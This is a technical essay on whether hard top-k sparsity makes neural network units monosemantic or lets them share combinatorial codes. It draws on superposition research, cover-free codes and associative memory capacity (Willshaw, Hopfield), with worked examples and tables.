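# Does a hard top-k limit on active units give one feature per unit, or combinations of shared units?

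## The question and the terms it uses

A top-k layer of a neural network computes an activation for each of its units on each input, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. k can be a tiny fraction of the number of units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with 8,192 units in each top-k layer, of which only eight could be active at a time.

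In ordinary language models, many units respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to understand unit by unit. If a hard limit allows only eight units to be active at once, each might come to have a single meaning. But the information could also lie in which eight are active, and then an observer would learn very little from one unit alone. People who build such layers have interpreted them in both ways. Korznikov and colleagues describe their neurons one at a time. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also has a language model select neurons in sets of eight, but interprets the sets by looking up which other words led to a similar selection.

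### A layer of six units

Suppose the input consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the layer has six units, A to F. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input:

A = 2x₁, B = 2x₂, C = 2x₃, D = x₁ + x₂, E = x₂ + x₃, F = x₁ + x₃

Each sum then passes through an activation function, here the common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For the input (3, 1, 0), the six resulting values are 6, 2, 0, 4, 1 and 3, so five units would be active without a limit. With k = 2, the limit keeps only A and D, and the layer's output is (6, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0). F is set to zero even though its value was 3. For the input (1, 3, 0), the limit keeps B and D, and the output is (0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 0). D has the same activation in both cases, so the two inputs can't be told apart from D alone.

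The layer computes TopK(ReLU(Vx)), where V is the weight matrix. A second matrix usually follows, so the block outputs a sum of at most k vectors, one per active unit, each scaled by its unit's activation. The case k = 1 is called winner-take-all.

A unit is one coordinate of the layer after its activation function. People usually call a unit of a trained network a neuron. Individual coordinates matter in a top-k layer because the layer compares them with one another, so the next matrix can't generally undo a rotation of the space. By contrast, one could rotate the whole space of a word embedding (the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word), undo the rotation in the next matrix, and have the same network with different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that a layer with special coordinates has a privileged basis. A privileged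 basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "past tense" or "French text". There is no universally accepted definition. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, settle for a property that most humans would recognise. Elhage and colleagues object that this leaves out properties we do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that helps a network predict how proteins fold. They prefer to define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admit that this is slightly circular.

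A monosemantic unit responds to only one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Whether a unit counts as monosemantic can depend on what counts as a feature. A unit that responds to "bank" beside a river and "bank" on a high street responds to two features if features are meanings, but only one if they are spellings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for not checking whether the inputs that activate an apparently polysemantic unit simply share a word form.

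### Few active units, many features per unit

Three quantities are easily confused here. Activation sparsity is how few units are active on an input, and researchers write the number of active units as L0. Feature sparsity is how few of all the possible features are present in an input. Selectivity is about how many features a unit represents across all inputs. The dispute is about selectivity. The top-k limit fixes activation sparsity, or at least caps L0, and feature sparsity is a property of the data.

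The table shows two imaginary layers, each with six units and k = 2. Every active unit has activation 1.

| Active units | Input to the colour-and-shape layer | Input to the mixed layer |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | red circle | past-tense verb |
| A, E | red square | dog |
| A, F | red triangle | Korean text |
| B, D | green circle | closing bracket |
| B, E | green square | a year |
| B, F | green triangle | loud noise |
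| C, D | blue circle | legal citation |
| C, E | blue square | sarcasm |
| C, F | blue triangle | name of a river |

In the mixed layer, two of the six units are active on each input, as the limit requires. Yet unit A responds to past-tense verbs, dogs and Korean text, and each of the other five units also responds to three unrelated features. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measures a unit's selectivity as the share of its activation energy (its average squared activation) that comes from the one cluster of inputs in which it specialises. A perfectly selective unit would score 1. If the nine features are equally common, every unit in the mixed layer scores one third.

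Monosemantic units also don't have to be sparsely active. If a layer has six monosemantic units, one for each of six features, and no limit on how many can be active, an input with all six features activates every unit. Feature sparsity can't be inferred from k either. If an input has five features and k is two, a layer with one unit per feature loses three of them.

A top-k layer could end up in any of four states after training, or in a mixture of them. The simplest is one unit per feature. Nine coloured shapes would then need nine units, and an active unit would show which coloured shape is present.

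A unit might instead respond to several mutually exclusive features. Suppose it responds to both chess openings and closing tags in web pages. The two never occur together, so sharing the unit does no harm as long as other units, or another part of the network, carry enough context to distinguish chess from code. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a report on small trained networks, raises this possibility.

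The colour-and-shape layer is an example of compositional reuse because unit A appears in three codes and means "red" in all of them. A later layer can therefore detect red from A alone.

The mixed layer reuses units arbitrarily. Unit A appears in the codes for three unrelated features, and only the whole pair has a meaning. A later layer can still recover each feature if its weights are set for the right pair. For example, a unit that adds A and D, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU will respond to past-tense verbs and to none of the other eight inputs.

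Both layers have a combinatorial code, in which a set of co-active units marks each input and every unit belongs to several sets. They also use the same nine pairs, so counting the active units or how often each one recurs can't distinguish the layers, and one has to look at what the inputs have in common. The coloured shapes come from Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023), which took them from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on codes in the brain. Olah argues that people use the phrase "distributed representation" for both composition and superposition, although they are different strategies that compete for the same space. Olah also treats the compositional code as one whose features are colours and shapes instead of coloured shapes. With those features, unit A is monosemantic. So the distinction between compositional reuse and one unit per feature depends on the choice of features, while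 arbitrary reuse stays arbitrary under any list of features that a human would find natural.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Superposition means representing more features than there are units or, more generally, more features than the space has dimensions. The features then have to overlap, either as directions in the space or as sets of units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two features in a single number h. One feature adds 1 to h and the other subtracts 1. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is right whenever at most one of them is present. When both are present, they cancel and the decoder reports neither. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's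 variance. That share is about 99 per cent at p = 0.01 and 57 per cent at p = 0.3, so superposition causes little error when features are sparse.

Polysemanticity is an observed property of units, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives reasons to distinguish the two, which people often treat as the same thing. Suppose two units compute f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are features. Both units are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But this isn't superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. Their directions are orthogonal, and adding or subtracting the units and halving the result recovers each feature exactly. Such mixtures can also be useful for the task itself. To multiply x by y, a network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with units that each respond to both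 x and y.

A layer that applies ReLU before the top-k step can't avoid overlap this way, because the method needs negative activations. If every feature can only add to units, two features that share a unit always have overlapping directions.

Features can also come to share a unit by accident, even when there are more units than features. In the toy network of *Incidental polysemanticity*, each feature tends to end up on the unit that matched it best before training. With m units, two given features start out on the same unit with probability 1/m, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. So 100 features and 1,000 units should produce about five collisions, although 100 units would be enough to give each feature its own. About half of the collisions survive training, because the two features push the unit in opposite directions and a later ReLU can separate them. A top-k layer with no negative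 activations would need some other way to tell the features apart, such as context. Each input in the experiment also contained only one feature, so a shared unit never had to represent two at once. The result is good evidence that spare units do not guarantee monosemantic ones, but weaker evidence about how often sharing occurs in a large model.

Whether such sharing counts as superposition depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues use one from Prieto and colleagues (2026), which requires features to have overlapping directions and be recoverable. Features can meet this definition even when they don't outnumber the dimensions. The older definition compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, so it rules out superposition when there are spare units.

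Superposition can occur without polysemantic units only in a space that has no meaningful individual units. A word embedding, for example, can hold more features than dimensions, but its coordinates are not special, so it makes no sense to ask what each one responds to. A top-k layer does have such units, so superposition there guarantees that some are polysemantic. If nine features each activate at least one of six units, some unit must respond to at least two features. However, finding polysemantic units does not establish superposition.

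If a network holds its features in superposition, one can try to separate them afterwards with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units, called latents. Given an activation vector x, a top-k SAE computes TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), multiplies the result by a second matrix W_dec and adds a second bias b_dec. The rebuilt vector is therefore b_dec plus a weighted sum of k columns of W_dec, and training brings it as close to x as possible. The SAE has many more latents than x has dimensions, in the hope that each feature can have its own. Some SAEs replace the hard limit with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the activation sizes, which encourages sparsity without fixing the number of active latents. A top-k SAE is itself a top-k layer, so the question about units applies to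 its latents as well as to neurons.

Researchers often use an automated interpretability score to judge whether a neuron or a latent has one meaning. A language model describes the unit from the inputs that activate it most strongly, then uses that description to guess whether other inputs activate it. Korznikov and colleagues test each description on 20 fresh inputs, ten of which activate the neuron, so blind guessing scores 0.5. The score measures predictability, which is close to selectivity but not the same, because a description that lists three unrelated topics could predict a polysemantic unit rather well. Coherent-looking examples are also fairly easy to find. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, random directions produced coherent patterns among their top examples about as often as trained neurons did.

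### Why a limit might help, and why it might not

Elhage and colleagues tried to build a network with less superposition, rather than unpack it after training, by using a soft form of competition between neurons. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each value by its softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to one and gives the largest number a disproportionately large share. The values (4, 0, 0, 0) come through almost unchanged, while each value in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A feature with a unit to itself keeps its strength and a feature spread over four units loses most of it, so this favours putting features on single units during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares the effect to lateral inhibition, in which an active nerve cell quiets its neighbours. In blinded tests, the share of neurons that a person could quickly interpret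 rose from 35 to 60 per cent, with a smaller gain in the largest model.

On its own, the new function reduced performance about as much as shrinking the model by 30 to 50 per cent. An extra normalisation step, which rescales the layer's whole output, restored the performance, but it also let small activations grow large again. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that some features had merely moved into those small activations, where they were harder to find than before.

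A hard limit stops that leak because units outside the top k have an activation of exactly zero, which rescaling can't change. Korznikov and colleagues object that soft sparsity offers no guarantee, and expect that in a wide layer with few active units "each neuron must specialise". A plausible reason is that a unit adds a vector in the same direction to the output whichever input activates it. If the unit responds to verbs, dogs and Korean text, that vector is unlikely to suit all three, and only k − 1 other active units can correct it. Dedicating a unit to one feature also uses little of a wide layer's capacity.

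A top-k limit restricts how many units respond, but not what each one responds to. The mixed layer in the table obeys the limit on every input, even though unit A responds to three features. The other unit active alongside A is enough to tell them apart. Sums of six fixed vectors cannot match nine arbitrary targets, but a later layer with thresholds can still separate all nine pairs, and the number of possible sets of active units grows quickly with the width of the layer. Even k = 1 does not force units to specialise, since a unit that serves several features can sometimes lower the training loss. "Must specialise" is therefore too strong as a logical claim, though it could still be a fair description of what training does when there are many units and only a few can be active at once.

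## How many features fit when only k units may be active

If exactly k of a layer's n units are active, and we count only which units are active, the layer can be in C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) states. For n = 100 and k = 5, there are 75,287,520 possible sets of active units. Each unit belongs to 3,764,376 of them, because any four of the other 99 units can complete the set. If each set represented a different feature, 100 units could represent about 75 million features.

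The number of possible sets of active units grows very fast with layer width. In *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, part of a theory of the brain's cortex, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) calculate that 2,048 units with 40 active allow 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ sets. Each top-k layer in the small language model of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 units with eight active, which allows about 5 × 10²⁶ sets.

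The number of distinguishable states can exceed C(n, k), because activations also differ in strength. Shi and colleagues point out that having finitely many units doesn't by itself limit the number of distinguishable states if activations have unlimited precision. Ten distinguishable strengths per active unit would multiply the 75 million by 100,000. But strength often has to represent how much of a feature is present, which leaves the choice of active units to represent which feature it is. The number of codes that the connections between units can store is a separate limit.

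### Several features at once

The figure of 75 million assumes that each input has only one feature. With k = 5, a five-unit code uses up the whole limit, so a second feature has nowhere to go. Raising k to 10 makes room for it but creates another problem. Suppose every set of five units is a code, and an input has two features whose codes don't overlap. The ten active units contain 252 different sets of five, and 126 different pairs of features would have produced exactly the same ten units. A later layer can't tell which pair is present. (Which attribute belongs to which object is a further problem, which remains even when every feature is readable.)

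The only remedy is to leave most of the sets unused. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate how well this works when the codes are picked at random. Suppose M features are present in a layer of n units, and each has a code of w units. A given unit is inactive with probability (1 − w/n)^M, so the chance of a false match, where all w units of a given absent feature are active, is about (1 − (1 − w/n)^M)^w. With 1,024 units and 20 features present, Ahmad and Hawkins get a false match about once in 680 for two-unit codes and once in 5.5 billion for 20-unit codes. But the longer codes use far more of the limit, with about a third of the layer active in the 20-unit case.

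### 505 features on 101 units

Chosen carefully, short codes can rule out false matches altogether as long as few features are present. Take 101 units, numbered 0 to 100 around a circle, and start with five sets:

{0, 1, 3, 25, 40}, {0, 7, 26, 36, 92}, {0, 27, 50, 80, 84}, {0, 46, 54, 59, 87}, {0, 52, 63, 83, 95}

Shifting each set around the circle by 0 to 100 steps gives 5 × 101 = 505 codes of five units each. The five starting sets contain 50 pairs of units, and each distance from 1 to 50, measured the short way round, occurs in exactly one pair. So any two units occur together in exactly one code, and two different codes share at most one unit. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a block design. Each unit belongs to 505 × 5/101 = 25 codes.

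Suppose each feature that is present adds 1 to each of its five units. To read a feature, a later unit adds up the activations of that feature's five units. If the feature is present, the sum is at least 5. If it is absent, each feature that is present adds at most 1 to the sum, because any two features share at most one unit. With up to four features present, the sum for an absent feature is at most 4, so a threshold between 4 and 5 always separates present features from absent ones.

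For example, suppose the features with codes {0, 7, 26, 36, 92}, {1, 2, 4, 26, 41}, {3, 10, 29, 39, 95} and {16, 25, 32, 51, 61} are present. They activate 19 units, because the first two share unit 26. The absent feature with code {0, 1, 3, 25, 40} has four of its five units active, but unit 40 is inactive, so the sum is 4 and the later unit correctly stays off. Four features never activate more than 20 units, so a top-k layer with k = 20 keeps all the active units. Fan, Darnell and Honary (1995) proved the general rule in *Superimposed codes for multiaccess binary adder channel*. If every code has w units and no two codes share more than c, a receiver can decode any combination of fewer than w/c codes.

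Every unit in this layer helps represent 25 features, which need not have anything in common. So units can be polysemantic even if a later layer must read several features at once without error.

The guarantee covers at most four features at once. If k is 25 and five features are present, they can cover all five units of an absent feature, one unit each. This is rare, happening in at most 505 × 24⁵, or about 4 billion, of the roughly 268 billion possible combinations of five features. A later layer that counts a feature as present whenever all five of its units are active therefore makes a mistake on at most 1.5 per cent of the combinations.

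If each feature instead has its own unit, the same 101 units represent only 101 features, but with k = 20, any 20 of them can be present at once.

| 101 units, k = 20 | Possible features | Safe at once | Features per unit | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-unit codes | 505 | 4 | 25 | about 31 |
| One unit per feature | 101 | 20 | 1 | about 69 |

The bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of feature combinations the layer can distinguish when it is full. There are about 2.7 billion ways to choose four features from 505, and about 6.7 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 from 101. So shared codes represent more features but carry less information in total.

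Which layout is better depends on the data. If an input never has more than four features, one unit per feature carries only about 22 bits, because most of the k units allowed to be active go unused, while shared codes carry 31. Shared codes are also the only choice if the network needs several hundred features. If inputs often have ten features at once, shared codes become unreliable or exceed the limit, and representing fewer features with one unit each is better.

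### A budget for active units

The comparison suggests a simple limit on how many units each feature can use. If m features are present and share no units with one another, and at most k units can be active, then each of those features can use at most k/m units on average. This follows from counting rather than from a published theorem, but it helps show which layouts a given k allows.

If m is below k, features can have codes of several units. With k = 20 and m = 4, there are five units for each feature. But the layer could also use one unit per feature and leave 16 places empty. The limit permits both layouts, so it doesn't determine which one training will produce.

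If m equals k, there is only one active unit available per feature, so a feature that takes two leaves another with none. For every feature to have an active unit, each must get exactly one. If several features shared a unit, its activation alone wouldn't show which of them had activated it. Each feature therefore needs its own unit if all of them are to be readable from the layer alone.

If an input contains m features and m is greater than k, at least m − k of them have no active unit to themselves. The layer can drop them or use one unit for a combination of features that tend to occur together, such as "French" and "legal text".

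Features that are present together can share active units, as two did in the example. This lets a few more features fit within the limit, but too much sharing causes false matches. Suppose a layer has more features than units, each feature always activates the same set of units, and a later layer must correctly read any m features present together by checking whether all of a feature's units are active. Then k must be at least m(m + 3)/2.

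We can prove this by removing each feature that has a private unit (one that no other feature uses), together with that unit, and repeating until no private units remain. Some features are left because there were more features than units to begin with. Take m of these remaining features. The first feature's code must have at least m + 1 units; otherwise m other features could cover it, one unit each. The second needs at least m units outside the first; otherwise the first feature and m − 1 others could cover it. Continuing this way, the m features together need at least (m + 1) + m + … + 2 = m(m + 3)/2 active units.

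When features share units, the number of active units needed grows with the square of m, the number of features present. Three features at once would need nine active units, one more than Korznikov and colleagues' model allows with k = 8. A layer of 8,192 units could represent 8,192 features, one per unit, with any eight readable at once. With three-unit codes, it could represent up to about 11 million features, but only any two would be readable at once. If the reading must always be correct, the layer can't have more features than units and still make any three readable at once. That is a strong reason for one unit per feature if a word in a text typically has many relevant features. But while the designer chooses k, m depends on the data and on what counts as one feature.

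### Superimposed codes

Kautz and Singleton (1964) studied this problem for file retrieval and data communication. Their paper, *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, introduced codes that remain readable when several are laid on top of one another. *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines the property as requiring that any m codes laid together do not cover any other code. The 505 codes above have this property for m = 4.

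Wei (2023), in *On Cover-Free Families*, surveys what mathematicians know about such codes. One bound, due to Erdős, Frankl and Füredi, limits the number of codes with w units each to C(n, t)/C(w − 1, t − 1), where t is w/m rounded up. For 100 units and five-unit codes, the limits are:

| Features present at once | Active units needed, at most | Largest possible number of features |
|---|---|---|
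| 1 | 5 | 75,287,520 |
| 2 | 10 | 26,950 |
| 3 or 4 | 15 or 20 | 1,237 |
| 5 or more | 25 or more | 100 |

These are upper bounds, and there may be no code that reaches them. The last row shows that with five features at once, five-unit codes are no better than one unit per feature, because five other features can cover any feature that lacks a private unit.

A better decoding method doesn't help much. If the units of m present features include all the units of an absent one, adding that feature leaves the active units unchanged, so no method that uses only which units are active can tell whether it is present. At best, such a method can handle five features at once with up to 1,237 codes, one step down the table.

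Larger layers and longer codes allow far more features. Wei describes a construction in which 992 units form 32 groups of 31, and each feature's code has one unit from every group. The codes are chosen so that any two share at most five units. Six active features then cover at most 30 of the 32 units of any absent feature, so any six can be identified. This gives 31⁶ codes, or about 888 million features, and each unit is used in 28.6 million of them. But having six features active at once requires k to be 192, almost a fifth of the layer.

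A general lower bound also applies to codes of any length. To represent F features and read any m of them, a layer needs at least c(m²/log m) log F units, where c is a constant. For a fixed m, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but doubling m takes nearly four times as many units.

The square comes from requiring every combination to be readable. The same mathematics describes group testing, in which a laboratory mixes many samples and tests the mixtures to find the few positive ones. Each test corresponds to a unit and each sample to a feature. *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (Inan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) considers m positive samples chosen at random from F, where m is much smaller than F. On the order of m log F tests are then enough if the laboratory accepts a small chance of error. A trained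 network can presumably tolerate some errors too, so the worst-case bounds probably understate how much its features could share units.

### Codes that use the whole layer

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap between the worst case and random combinations for codes with real-valued activations. They give each feature a direction in the space of units and add up the directions of the features present. To read a feature, they measure how far the sum points in that feature's direction, add a negative bias and apply ReLU. The reading succeeds if the result is positive for exactly the features that are present.

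If there are many more features than units and the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible, with every two overlapping by the same amount, every combination can be recovered up to a size of about half the square root of the number of units. For random combinations and suitably spread directions, recovery works with high probability as long as the expected number of features present is well below the number of units divided by the logarithm of the number of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with 50 features in 25 units. Their theorem guarantees recovery of every combination of up to three features here, but their example recovers a combination of six.

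These are not top-k codes, because a direction generally has positive and negative values on all the units, and nothing limits how many units are active. The theorems therefore show what a given width permits, but a top-k layer can be wide enough and still have too few active units. The required width also depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features present, while a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width only proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A later layer of a network is more like the linear map.

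### Computing with shared units

A network must also compute new features from the ones it has, which takes more units than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that compute many logical ANDs, such as "French and legal", with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition. F outputs can be ordered in F! ways, so a network design that can produce any order needs about F log F bits in its weights to specify which one. A layer of n units has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Representing F features without computing them can take as few as about log F units.

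Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a single layer from which one can read the AND of every pair of F features. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and activates when at least two of them are present. To read a given pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both features. One of their theorems shows that about √F neurons are enough when the inputs are themselves in superposition, ignoring logarithmic factors, though their abstract gives the larger figure of F^(2/3). Shi and colleagues explain why this is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though there are about F²/2 pairs. The limit applies to a design that can handle any ordered list, whereas the list of all pairs is one fixed function.

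The layer that Hänni and colleagues describe would not work under a tight top-k limit. In its simplest version, each pair of features shares about log⁴ F neurons, where F is the number of features, and all of these neurons activate when both features are present. With a million features, computing a single AND therefore activates tens of thousands of neurons.

How many features fit also depends on how strict the error requirement is. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, store features as random directions and give each pairwise AND its own readout unit. When m is very small compared with F, the stored vector needs a width of between 2m log F and 16m log F. A width of 2m log F is enough to make every output correct on nearly all inputs. Making the average number of errors approach zero takes 4m log F, even with the best threshold, because many ANDs share the same features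 and a rare bad input therefore produces many errors at once.

### Capacity and training

All of these codes are either designed or random, and training may well produce something else. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a layer of 50 ReLU neurons, with no top-k limit, to compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features, of which two were present at a time on average. When they trained the network on squared error, it learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the others.

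Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the same network on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. It learned all 100 features about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. When they moved the activations of one feature onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every case they tried, so the choice of neurons identified the feature. The network had the capacity for this shared code under both losses, but it learned the code only when the loss heavily penalised ignoring features.

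## What associative memories store with sparse codes

A layer's connections to the next layer can produce the right outputs for only a tiny share of the layer's possible sets of active units. The theory of associative memory gives an estimate of how many. An associative memory is a network that stores patterns of activity in its connections and recalls a pattern when given a cue, such as part of that pattern or a different pattern.

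### The Willshaw network

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, described a memory for pairs of patterns. It has n input units, n output units and a switch between every input unit and every output unit. All switches are initially off, and each pattern has exactly k active units. To store a pair, the network permanently turns on the switch between every active input unit and every active output unit. To recall an output pattern, the network activates the matching input pattern, and an output unit becomes active if all k active input units connect to it through switches that are on.

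Willshaw and colleagues give an example with eight input units, eight output units and four pairs:

| Active input units | Active output units |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |

Storing the four pairs turns on 32 of the 64 switches. The last three input patterns activate exactly the right output units, but the first also wrongly activates output unit 3. The third pair had turned on that unit's switch from input 2, and the fourth had turned on its switches from inputs 1 and 3, so these two unrelated pairs together linked all three inputs to the unit, though no single pair did. Such errors become more common as more switches are turned on.

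Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, works out how many pairs fit if the patterns are random and independent. One pair turns on a given switch with probability k²/n². After R pairs, the switch is still off with probability (1 − k²/n²)^R, or about e^(−Rk²/n²). If p is the share of switches that are on, then

R = −(n/k)² ln(1 − p)

An output unit that should stay inactive becomes active only if all k of its switches from the cue are on. If a fraction p of all switches are on, this has probability p^k, so each recall wrongly activates about (n − k)p^k units. When half the switches are on, the network has stored (n/k)² ln 2 pairs, and each recall wrongly activates about one unit if k = log₂ n.

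With n = 1,000 and k = 10, this gives 6,931 pairs. Each unit belongs to about 69 patterns, and the expected number of spurious units is 990/1,024, or 0.97.

Choosing k near log₂ n stores the most information per switch. A pattern carries roughly k log₂ n bits. If we keep the number of spurious units at one, R patterns together carry ln p × ln(1 − p)/ln 2 bits per switch. This expression is symmetric in p and 1 − p and peaks at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69 bits. Real networks fall short of that limit. For n = 1,024, Willshaw's more exact calculation gives about three quarters of it.

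The network would store more patterns with a smaller k. By the same formulas, 1,000 units with k = 4 could store about 12,200 patterns with one spurious unit per recall. But each pattern would carry 35 bits instead of 78, and one spurious unit is a larger error among four correct units than among ten.

### One unit per pattern, and half the units per pattern

The best-known associative memory, the Hopfield network, uses dense patterns, with about half the units active in each. Every pair of units shares a connection, which each stored pattern strengthens if the two units are in the same state and weakens otherwise. *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard capacities for a Hopfield network of N units, which are about 0.138N random patterns if a small share of the recalled units may be wrong, and N/(2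 ln N) if recall must be free of errors.

A Hopfield network recalls a pattern from a version of the same pattern. The Willshaw network can do this too if each pattern is paired with itself. With the whole pattern as the cue, its estimated capacity stays about the same.

| Memory with 1,000 units | Active units per pattern | Patterns stored | Patterns in which each unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|
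| One unit per pattern | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Willshaw network | 10 | about 6,900 | about 69 |
| Hopfield network, some wrong units | about 500 | about 138 | about 69 |
| Hopfield network, no wrong units | about 500 | about 72 | about 36 |

A unit can be active in as many patterns in the Hopfield network as in the Willshaw network, yet the Willshaw network stores 50 times as many patterns. So the advantage comes from sharing units while keeping few active in each pattern. In the Willshaw network, a pattern with ten active units turns on only one switch in 10,000. With 500 active units, a single pattern would turn on a quarter of the switches, and three would turn on 58 per cent.

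*Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) reports that a Hopfield network whose connections can take only two values stores about 0.10N patterns, which would be 100 here, with N = 1,000. Two-valued connections therefore do not explain the difference.

The sparse patterns' advantage is smaller when measured in bits, because each dense pattern carries up to 1,000 bits. The 138 dense patterns hold at most 138,000 bits, while the sparse ones hold about 540,000. The advantage also shrinks when the cue is incomplete. Willshaw calculates that if the cue is half of the pattern, the best k is about 2 log₂ n. For 1,000 units, this gives 20 active units per pattern and about 1,700 patterns.

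A memory with one unit per pattern can store more bits per switch than a Willshaw network. If 1,000 input units each have their own switches to 1,000 output units, any input unit can produce any output pattern, so every switch stores one full bit. A Willshaw network stores at most 0.69 bits per switch, but it can respond to more different cues, which matters if a layer must distinguish more inputs than it has units.

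### Capacity at low activity

Palm, in *On associative memory* (1980), calculated how much information the same kind of network can store and also found a limit of ln 2 bits per switch. Researchers later studied whether networks with graded connections could gain as much from sparse patterns.

Hopfield's original rule can't store more than a few sparse patterns. According to *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*, a network that uses this rule can recall fewer than 1 + 1/a² patterns, where (1 + a)/2 is the share of active units. With 1 per cent of units active, a is −0.98, so the network can recall at most two patterns. This is because any two such patterns agree on about 98 per cent of the units, nearly all of them inactive in both. Subtracting the average activity from each pattern before storing it solves the problem.

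In 1988, Tsodyks and Feigelman showed how much a network with such a correction can store. If a small share f of the units is active, the capacity is about

1/(2f |ln f|) patterns per unit

*Models of delay activity* (Seung, 2002) explains why the number of stored patterns rises as f falls. During recall, a unit that should be active receives an input 1 higher than a unit that should be inactive. The other stored patterns add noise with variance αf, where α is the number of patterns per unit. Halving f therefore allows about twice as many patterns at the same noise level, apart from the logarithm.

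For f = 0.01, the formula gives 10.9 patterns per unit, or about 10,900 patterns in a network of 1,000 units. But the formula is exact only as f approaches zero in a very large network. With 10,900 patterns stored in 1,000 units, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.33, a third of the gap between active and inactive units, and errors would be common. The Willshaw figure of 6,900 allows only one spurious unit, so the two figures are not evidence that graded connections are better.

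Amari (1989) proposed a network whose connections count how many patterns contain both units, whereas the connections in a Willshaw network record only whether any pattern does. Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, prove that both networks can store on the order of N²/(log N)² patterns in N units if the number of active units is proportional to log N. The corresponding figure for a Hopfield network is N/(2 log N). Counting does not change the order of growth, which suggests that sparsity matters more than the precision of the connections.

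Amari expected a network to do much worse if the number of active units varied between patterns. Gripon and colleagues found that the order of growth stays the same, but Willshaw calculated a substantial loss for the switch network. If each unit is active independently with a fixed probability, the limit falls from 0.69 to 0.53 bits per switch, and the network stores fewer than half as many patterns. Most of the loss comes from cues with too few active units, because each missing unit roughly doubles the chance of a spurious output. A top-k layer that always has exactly k active units avoids this loss.

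Gripon and colleagues also study recall with a top-k step in place of a fixed threshold. At each step, the network keeps the c units with the strongest input, where c is the number of active units in each stored pattern. In their simulations, repeating this step improved recall of partly erased patterns. When the network instead kept only the units tied for the strongest input, recall did not improve after the first step.

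### Higher-order memories

Recent research has mostly been on dense associative memories, also called modern Hopfield networks. These compare the current state with every stored pattern and raise each overlap to a high power, so the best match counts for much more than the rest. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) summarises the effect on capacity, which grows linearly with the number of units in the classical network, polynomially if the overlap enters as a power, and exponentially if it enters as an exponential.

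*On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities* (Löwe and Vermet, 2026) applies the idea to sparse patterns, using versions of the Willshaw and Amari networks in which each connection joins d units instead of two. These networks can store on the order of N^d/(log N)^d patterns, which matches the earlier result when d = 2. However, joining every group of d units takes about N^d connections, and each pattern carries on the order of (log N)² bits, so the information per connection at this load shrinks as d rises above two. The theorems guarantee only that any one given pattern is stable when the network starts from it. They do not cover damaged cues or the stability of all patterns at once.

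Low activity can hurt a dense associative memory. Sakurai and colleagues analyse networks in which a fixed share of the units, less than half, is active in each pattern on average. When the overlap is raised to the fourth power, the capacity drops from the order of N³/ln N to at most the order of N². The other stored patterns then push systematically against the units in the more common state, instead of adding noise that averages out. In their approximation, a correction that depends on the overall activity restores the higher capacity. So sparse codes help only if the network is designed for them, which is consistent with the failure of Hopfield's original rule.

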